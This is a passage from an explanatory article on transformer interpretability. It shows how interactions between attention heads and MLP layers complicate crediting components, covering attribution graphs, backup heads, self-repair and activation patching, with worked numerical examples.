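Normalization also comes before each attention and MLP layer, so one component can weaken another without writing anything that cancels its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note that the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth makes room for new information. A layer that writes with a larger magnitude increases the normalization denominator and so scales down older information without having to erase it.

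Attention begins with a multiplication. A head scores each token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key. Both come from streams that are themselves sums. If components a₁ and a₂ supply the query and b₁ and b₂ supply the key, the score expands into four products:

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each product in the attention score comes from a pair of components and is zero if either is missing. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes the same dependence in terms of learned features: the score is high when features in the query and the key align. We can divide the score among the components that contribute to the key if we hold the query fixed, or among those that contribute to the query if we hold the key fixed.

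The head then converts the scores into attention weights with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If a head attends to two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.50. If the first token's score is 2 higher, its weight is 0.88, and if it is 4 higher, its weight is 0.98. Suppose two components each add 2 to the first token's score. Starting from equal scores, each component alone raises the weight by 0.38, but both together raise it by only 0.48, so they are redundant. If the first token starts 4 behind, the same components are synergistic, because either one alone raises the weight from 0.02 to 0.12, while both together raise it to 0.50. Whether they are redundant or synergistic therefore depends on the scores that the rest of the prompt produces.

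### Attention weight times value

An attention head multiplies each attention weight by the value at that token and adds up the products. We can measure a token's value as the number of logits the head would add if it gave that token all its attention. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 on a baseline prompt, and a weight of 0.8 and a value of 4 on the prompt we want to explain.

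| | Value = 1 | Value = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight = 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The output rises from 0.2 to 3.2, a change of 3.0. Changing only the weight raises it by 0.6, and so does changing only the value. The remaining 1.8, or 60 percent of the change, is the interaction, which belongs to neither factor alone. It equals the change in the weight multiplied by the change in the value, 0.6 × 3.

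As with components A and B earlier, if we change the factors one at a time, their shares depend on the order. The weight gets 20 percent of the change if it goes first and 80 percent if the value goes first.

The size of the interaction depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline had a weight of 0.7 and a value of 3.5, the output would rise by 0.75, of which 0.05, or about 7 percent, would be interaction. If both baselines were zero, changing either factor alone would leave the output at zero, so all of the 3.2 would be interaction. Lewontin's opponents were right to treat additivity as a first approximation when changes are small, as in the first example. Ablations can make much larger changes, since they usually replace a component's whole output.

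Taking logarithms would turn this product into a sum, but a head adds up such products over many tokens, and the residual stream adds up the outputs of many heads. Logarithms don't distribute over addition, so the change of scale that worked for g × e doesn't work here.

Sober's reason for refusing to divide the credit also applies here, as it does to the man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks. The value is in logits, while the weight is a fraction with no unit. The head as a whole supplied 3.2 logits, but we can't say how many came from the components that directed its attention and how many from those that supplied the information it moved.

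### Neurons with thresholds

Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the normalized stream, which is additive while the scale is fixed, and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother version. If two components each add 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron with a built-in offset of −1.5, the neuron behaves like an AND gate, because its output is zero with either component alone and 0.5 with both.

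Ameisen and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To calculate 36 + 59, the model uses learned features that respond to a final digit of 6 or 9. These feed another feature that detects the combination and promotes answers ending in 5. Reversing the activation of either digit's features suppressed the whole final-digit pathway but left the pathway that estimates the answer's size mostly intact. With the features for 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95.

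The model needs the intermediate feature because a single feature that adds one part from each number and then applies a threshold can't detect only the pairs that add up to 5. To detect all of those pairs, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Before the threshold, its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the others must be positive too, so the feature will also be active for a wrong sum.

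Interactions between entire MLP layers can be large. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP layer after the first changed the IOI logit difference little, but ablating all of those later layers together reduced it to −1.1.

### Freezing the attention patterns

One way to restore additivity is to hold the attention weights fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and forcing the model to use them on the second. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalization, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. In the example of the weight and the value, this means fixing the weight at 0.8 and crediting all 3.2 logits to whatever supplied the value.

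Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to models with MLP layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP outputs using a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were chosen from those that the original model got right with a confidence below 80 percent.

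To study a single prompt, they also add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They hold the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. It also gives them an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, features, error terms and logits. Each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

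Ameisen and colleagues evaluate a graph with two scores. They first replace the edges with their absolute values and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the proportion of the total path strength reaching the logits that starts at input tokens rather than error terms. If a logit gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from errors, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is more lenient. It measures how much of the direct input to the important nodes does not come from error terms, so input from a feature counts toward the score even when that feature's own input comes from error terms.

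In one pair of graphs presented as representative, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The other, built with a simpler method that uses a separate transcoder for each layer, has a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. Removing less influential nodes lowers both scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. For an example about acronyms, a graph with 236 nodes has a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes has a score of 0.70.

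A replacement score of 0.61 therefore means that features carry 61 percent of the absolute path strength in a linear stand-in for the model, on one prompt, with attention weights held fixed. This can differ from their share of the logit. If features add 5 to a logit and error terms subtract 4, the net input is 1, but the features get 5 ÷ 9, or 56 percent, of the absolute strength.

The score also leaves out whatever determined the attention weights, because those weights are frozen. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation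 makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

They tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The result is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter, though the researchers also kept the attention weights fixed in their interventions. They point out that this almost guarantees that the experiment will confirm a direct edge, so the test is informative mainly about effects that pass through other features. When they perturbed the linear stand-in and the original model in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They suspect that the frozen denominators are one reason the sizes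 of the effects differed so much.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) brings attention back into attribution graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. This can show why the induction head attended to "Sally", but the credit for an attention score still belongs to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers build attribution graphs and test them by changing the features.

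### Passing credit through a lookup

Chen and colleagues also freeze parts of the model, but they send some of the credit back to the components that determined the attention weights. Their decomposition rests on two assumptions. One is that components read from a residual stream that is the sum of earlier outputs. The other is that attention heads and MLP layers both work like a lookup in a table, which they write as:

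output = φ(S) U

S is a set of scores, φ is the function that turns them into selection weights, and U is the set of values to select from. For an attention head, S contains the query-key scores, φ is softmax, and U contains the information at each token. For an MLP layer, S contains the inputs to the neurons, φ is ReLU or GELU, and U contains the fixed vector that each neuron writes. If φ(S) is held at its values from the original run, the output is a weighted sum of the values in U.

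The procedure, called UNPACK, starts from the direct effects on the logits and works backwards. It divides a component's credit among the entries in its table, in proportion to how much each one supplied, and then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. At an attention head, the suppliers of the query, the suppliers of the key and the suppliers of the value each get one third of the credit. In the example with an output of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 logits, the components that determined the weight get about 2.13 and those that supplied the value get about 1.07. The proportions would be the same for any weight and value. Chen and colleagues chose the thirds as a convention, and they don't follow from the multiplication.

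When components partly cancel, one must also choose what to divide their contributions by. If two components supply 10 and −9, the total is 1 and their shares of it are 1,000 and −900 percent. UNPACK prevents such extreme shares by dividing by at least 80 percent of the sum of the absolute values, which here is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2. The shares become 66 and −59 percent, which add up to 7 percent instead of 100 because they are no longer percentages of the net effect.

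Chen and colleagues compared part of the decomposition with the effects of removing components. For each component, they measured how strongly its output affects the scores S in later attention heads, and separately in later MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's output from what those layers read, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. In five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between the two measurements among components in the same layer averaged between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for MLPs.

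These correlations are strong, but they don't validate the percentages of credit. The scores in this test come from an earlier step, before UNPACK passes any credit backwards, so they don't depend on the division into thirds. A rank correlation also tests only the order of the components' importance, not whether one matters twice as much as another. Because the researchers removed one component at a time, the test doesn't measure interactions between components.

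Credit did not match causal effect when Chen and colleagues traced the name mover heads' inputs on the IOI task. One head in the first layer received 13.3 percent of the credit, while an S-inhibition head, which Wang and colleagues had shown to steer the name movers, received 1.5 percent. On control prompts in which no name repeats, the S-inhibition head's share fell to 0.6 percent, but the first-layer head's was still 13.6 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that heads in the first layer act like a constant offset, contributing about the same amount whether or not the task is present. Separating this background from the task required suitable control prompts, which they lacked for the greater-than task.

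## Backup components and self-repair

In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads copy the correct name to the output on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, with the name movers ablated, and found that other heads were now copying the correct name. They called the eight with the most direct influence backup name mover heads.

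In the intact model, four of the backups behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first mention of the subject, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

After an ablation, later components can change in a way that offsets part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. As a result, the effect of ablating a component can understate what the component was doing. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

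### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the final token with its output on other prompts.

They then compared two measurements of each layer. Its direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use.

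Part of the reason was that other attention layers compensated. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one write more strongly in favour of the preferred token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers often wrote against the preferred token in the intact model, but did so less when the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

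In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits. McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation explained 92 percent of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This measures how closely the compensation tracked the size of the loss from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss it made up.

This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, although it may still play a part in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favor networks that still work when parts fail.

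A toy model shows how two different mechanisms can hide a component's role. Suppose a component writes 3. In the first version, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one wrote, so the output is 0 whether or not the first component is running. In the second, the later component writes nothing while the first one is running and writes 3 when it is missing, so the output is 3 either way. Ablating the first component has no effect in either version, but only the second contains a backup.

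### Repair in single heads

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most of the models they used a million tokens. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated:

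self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head reduces its direct effect from 0.5 to zero but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This 0.3 is the combined effect of all changes downstream of the head, and the formula doesn't separate them.

Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some repair, but it was rarely complete. It varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of ablating it.

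Some of the repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its spread s. If the spread changes to s′ after the ablation, and no later component changes its output, then:

change in logit = (s ÷ s′ − 1) × original logit + (s ÷ s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes s ÷ s′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which means the 2 percent change in scale has repaired 38 percent of the loss.

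The amount depends on the baseline. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M reduced the spread on 91 percent of the selected tokens when the baseline was the head's output on other text, and on all of them when the baseline was zero.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they regard the result as a rough indication. They add that the figure could partly reflect normalization repairing more than the whole direct effect in 30 percent of cases. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different fraction. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it lowers the output by 0.4, self-repair is 0.6. A normalization effect of 0.3 is then 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

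### Help that arrives and opposition that stops

Rushing and Nanda traced more of the repair to what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head just before that layer, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

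Later papers also distinguish backup from copy suppression, in which heads write against a token that earlier components have promoted. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M, the backup response grew while copy suppression fell almost to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model, and that the seven IOI heads that fit its account are all counterweights rather than replacements.

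To explain genuine backups, Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving on a running guess. Several heads might be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and leave a signal that it is done, and if that head is missing, a later one would do it instead. As evidence, they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. But they note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the idea may apply only to some tasks.

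### Ablating the primary heads first

A backup can be impossible to detect by testing components one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with an example equivalent to the following formula, where q is the primary component and b the backup:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

The output is 1 unless both components are 0, as with an OR gate. While q is 1, neither ablating b nor changing it slightly affects the output, because b is multiplied by 1 − q. So b's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can all be the same as those of a component that is never used.

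The CoAx method therefore measures the effect of each candidate head twice. Researchers first choose a primary set of heads, here the three name movers. They then ablate each of the other 141 heads, once with the name movers running and once with them ablated, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows in the second case. CoAx measures the effect on the model's whole output distribution, so researchers don't need to supply the right answer.

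For the logit difference, this growth has a simple relation to interaction. With one primary head A and one candidate B, it is:

[v(B) − v(none)] − [v(AB) − v(A)]

This growth is the interaction between A and B with its sign reversed, so a backup is a head that is redundant with the primary one. With three primary heads, the growth combines all of the candidate's interactions with them, including those that involve three or four heads at once. CoAx measures this total but not how much each interaction contributes.

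Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by the probability that it places a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. CoAx scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ranking heads by their ablation effects in the intact model and 0.67 for the best gradient-based ranking of the intact model. Two other rankings that need no ablation did about as well as CoAx. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name scored 0.96, but that requires knowing what name movers do. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx's score dropped to about 0.40, so the method was detecting a relation to the name movers, not just a general response to damage. Normalization doesn't explain the result either,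 because holding it fixed raised the score to 0.98.

### Eleven heads together

The same experiments show that ablating components separately can badly underestimate their combined effect. The intact model has a logit difference of 2.57 on these prompts. This is lower than the 3.56 Wang and colleagues measured because Gong and colleagues used different prompts, all from a single template.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
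|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the eleven heads one at a time lowers the logit difference by a total of 26 percent, but ablating them together lowers it by 51 percent. The excess comes from the interaction between the name movers and the backups, because within each group the joint loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual losses. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they have been ablated. If we treat each group as one component, the interaction is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, which indicates strong redundancy.

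Gong and colleagues report that a random set of eleven heads is roughly additive, with a ratio of about 1 between the joint loss and the sum of the individual losses. This makes it unlikely that ablating just any eleven heads would produce such a gap. But they give only the ratio, and most heads matter little to this task, so ablating a random set may have had too little effect to reveal an interaction. They also used a baseline of zero for these losses. CoAx's ranking held up with three other baselines, but they did not report the joint loss for those.

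The direct effects show where the compensation comes from:

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Components other than heads account for the small remainder. Gong and colleagues credit the documented backups with preserving the behaviour, but by their figures, slightly more of the compensation came from the other 133 heads. Together, those heads opposed the correct name before the ablation and favoured it afterwards. The figures don't show how much of this change came from opposition stopping and how much from new support.

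### How far the method has been tested

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with documented backups to check against. The check is partly circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers and looking at direct effects. A ranking based on the change in direct effects scored 0.97, higher than CoAx. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues compiled a second list of five likely backups without ablating the name movers. CoAx scored 0.98 on that list, and intact-model ablation scored 0.44.

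A ranking can also score highly with undocumented heads near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were in CoAx's top eight, and about six were in its top 20. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with CoAx's top eight, then compared the result with ablating the name movers together with the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for randomly chosen heads. They describe the match as close, but 0.99 is a large gap when ablating the whole documented set lowers the logit difference by 1.30.

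CoAx's top eight choices helped to complete the circuit. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both an isolated circuit and the full model, then measured how much the two responses differed. The difference was 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.24 with CoAx's choices.

Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Twelve tests across four kinds of head compared each candidate's CoAx score with the damage done by preventing that candidate from responding. The rank correlation was positive in eleven, but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the main induction heads and then ten heads chosen by CoAx always did more damage than ablating the main heads and then ten random ones. On average, though, a gradient-based ranking of heads in the intact models did slightly better than CoAx. Researchers using CoAx must also decide which heads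 are primary, and nearly all of the tests concern attention heads, not MLP layers.

### Should the backup be allowed to respond?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation. Sober's distinction between contribution and difference made applies here. Suppose gravity exerts 5 units of force on the particle in his example, and another force of 4 units switches on whenever gravity is absent. Gravity contributed 5 units, and the other force contributed nothing because it was never on. But without gravity the total force would have been only 1 unit lower, so gravity made a difference of 1 unit.

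The measured effect of ablating the name movers depends on which other components we allow to respond. Ordinary ablation caused a loss of 0.28. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while freezing the documented backups at their intact outputs, the loss increased by 0.57, to 0.85.

| What may respond to the ablation | Loss | Share of 2.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.52 | 98% |
| Everything except the 8 backups | 0.85 | 33% |
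| Everything | 0.28 | 11% |

The argument for preventing the backups from responding is that we want to know what the name movers did on a run in which they were working. The backups' additional output belongs to a different run, just as Watson's shot belongs to a different story from the one in which Holmes fired. Some of the response may also be an artefact of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce and that the model was not trained to handle.

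The case for letting the backups respond is that their response is part of how the model works. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know what the model will do afterwards, and a prediction based on the name movers' direct effect would be wrong by 2.24 logits. Freezing the backups also creates an artificial state, because it holds their outputs at the values they had when the name movers were intact.

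Freezing all later components would also give a previous token head no credit, since it works entirely by changing what later heads do. We would therefore have to freeze only the backups and let the components that ordinarily use a component's output respond, which requires knowing which are which. Heads that suppress a copied name are hard to classify. Unlike backups, they were already active in the intact model, but they were responding partly to what the name movers wrote. If we freeze them when we remove the name movers, they keep suppressing a signal that is no longer there.

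Researchers who only want to decide which heads belong in a circuit can sometimes avoid the choice. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides part of their effect. This argument is weaker when repair is nearly complete. Ablating a single name mover lowers the logit difference by only about 0.10 on average, or 4 percent, so a search that kept only heads with large ablation effects could miss the ones that write the answer.

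## How large the interactions are when measured

The name movers and their backups interact strongly, but they are only eleven heads in one small model. Interactions measured elsewhere range from near zero to larger than the effects themselves. Much of this research draws on mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that bypasses it.

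### Direct and indirect effects

A medical researcher might ask how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. The drug is the treatment and blood pressure is the mediator. For a transformer, the treatment is a change of prompt, such as replacing a baseline prompt that has three unrelated names with the IOI prompt. The mediator is a component such as an attention head. Information from the prompt can also reach the output without passing through that head, via the residual stream and other heads in the same layer.

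Let A be the head and B everything that bypasses it. Each can take its values from either prompt, so there are four possible runs, and later components recompute their outputs in every one. Suppose the four results are the same as in the first invented model: v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 4. Then:

total effect = v(AB) − v(none) = 4

indirect effect = v(A) − v(none) = 3

direct effect = v(B) − v(none) = 2

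total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction = 3 + 2 − 1

The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total only if the interaction is zero. We can make them add up by measuring the indirect effect by removal, as v(AB) − v(B) = 2, and adding the direct effect of 2, but this assigns the whole interaction to the head. If we measure the direct effect by removal instead, the interaction goes to everything else and the sum is 3 + 1. Choosing between these measurements is the same arbitrary choice as deciding which component to switch on first.

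### Two scores for one head

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply this analysis to activation patching, the kind of ablation in which the replacement value comes from another prompt. A researcher can run the IOI prompt and give one head its output from the baseline prompt. The resulting loss is the head's removal effect, v(AB) − v(B). Or the researcher can run the baseline prompt and give the head its output from the IOI prompt. The resulting gain is its restoration effect, v(A) − v(none). The two differ by exactly the interaction:

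removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

Most researchers rank components by removal, so their scores include the interaction whether or not they know it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts, each with its own baseline prompt containing three unrelated names. These are some of the averages, in units of logit difference:

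| Head | Class | Restoration effect | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.6 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.1 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous token | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

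For most of these heads, the interaction roughly equals or exceeds the larger of the two effects. Restoring the strongest name mover to a baseline run raises the logit difference by 2.6, but removing it from a normal run lowers it by only 0.3. For the induction head, removal has the larger effect. This head supplies information about which name has repeated, but the baseline prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the head there leaves the later heads with no relevant name to copy.

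Excluding the interaction from a head's score creates a different problem, as the rankings by Vaidvanathan and colleagues show. The restoration effect excludes the interaction, and they describe it as the effect that flows purely through the component, which makes the interaction sound like contamination. But the restoration effect underrates previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, placing only one of the nine among the top 26, while the removal effect places all nine there. The removal effect underrates name movers instead, ranking the strongest one twelfth, while the restoration effect ranks it first.

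### Similar prompts, small interactions

The size of the interaction depends on three things, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues combine in one formula. In simplified form it is:

interaction = change in the head's output × change in what bypasses it × average curvature

Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight-line response. In the full formula, the two changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, so the directions of the changes also matter. The earlier example multiplied an attention weight by a value. A product has a curvature of 1, so the interaction was the change in the weight times the change in the value, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

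Halving both changes roughly halves the effects but reduces the interaction to about a quarter, so additivity becomes a better approximation. Shrinking only the change in the head's output doesn't have this benefit, because the interaction and the head's effect shrink together. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads towards their baseline values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts.

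They also compared the ranking of heads by removal with the ranking by restoration. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly when the prompts were similar:

| Task | How the baseline prompt differs | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
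| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation was sometimes much lower, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. These correlations depend on how all the heads are ranked, and most heads matter little to the task. Small differences among those heads can lower the correlation, so it is only an indirect measure of how large the interactions are.

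Interactions were also rare in transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into network weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method that ignores interactions can pass the test and still fail on a trained language model.

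### The circuit and the other 118 heads

A head's interaction with everything that bypasses it doesn't show which other components are involved. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablate components together. They prove that the loss from ablating a set equals the sum of the losses from ablating each component alone, plus a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions. Like Lewontin's equation for variance, this equation holds for any process, so only the measured sizes of the terms are informative.

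They define cross-interaction as the loss from ablating components together minus the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone, so it has the opposite sign to v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none). In the invented model, the separate losses are 2 and 1 and the joint loss is 4, so the cross-interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and the interaction is −1. The figures below have the sign of the cross-interaction reversed, so a positive number again means synergy.

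Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit reduced the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 reduced it by 1.44. But ablating all 144 reduced it by only 3.68, which is less than the loss from ablating the circuit alone. The interaction between the two groups was therefore 2.52, allowing for rounding. With the circuit running, the other heads helped. Without it, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08. If we take the 3.68 as the effect to explain, the shares are:

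| | Circuit | Other heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 61% | −29% | 32% |
| Measured by removal | 129% | 39% | 168% |

These ablations covered every token position and took each baseline from a single prompt. This may be why the loss outside the circuit was larger than the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues measured using averaged baselines.

Interactions between individual heads were smaller, but each S-inhibition head had a positive interaction with every previous token, duplicate token and induction head. These interactions ranged from close to zero to 0.50. We would expect this if the S-inhibition heads depend on information from those other heads.

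The S-inhibition heads had negative interactions with the two negative name movers, ranging from −0.11 to −0.63. A negative interaction usually means redundancy, but these heads do different jobs. Ablating one S-inhibition head halved the harm done by a negative name mover, from 1.25 to 0.62, so the negative name mover does more harm when the S-inhibition head is running. We can read a negative interaction as redundancy only when both components help.

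The backups varied in how strongly they interacted with the name movers. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues treated the three name movers as one group, two of the eight backups had interactions of −0.60 and −0.26 with it. The other six, including all four that behave most like name movers, had interactions of at most 0.10 in size. Gong and colleagues found strong redundancy between the name movers and the backups in conditional co-ablation experiments, but they used different prompts and a baseline of zero.

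### A chain of MLPs with an overlap

Wang and colleagues ablated groups of heads when they described the IOI circuit, but Hanna and colleagues did not do so for the greater-than circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore ablated the first four MLP layers (0 to 3) in pairs. They replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts whose start year ended in 01, and measured the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the others.

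| MLP layers | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.134 |

Hanna and colleagues described these layers as mostly a chain, in which later layers use the output of earlier ones. A chain should produce positive interactions, because ablating an early layer removes the later ones' input. MLP2 does not fit this pattern. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 24 percent more than the sum. All six interactions kept the same sign when the baseline came from individual prompts instead of averages.

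Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3. For MLP1 this could be self-repair, since MLP2 runs later and can respond to the ablation. But MLP2 runs before MLP3, so it can't respond when MLP3 is ablated. The negative interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 shows that their functions overlap, and any response must come from MLP3 or later components. Because an interaction is symmetric, we can't use it to determine which component compensates for the other.

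### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort interactions into three types. They work with edges, the connections through which one component feeds another, and compare the way edges combine to logic gates. They built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads, which produced these values:

| Gate | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
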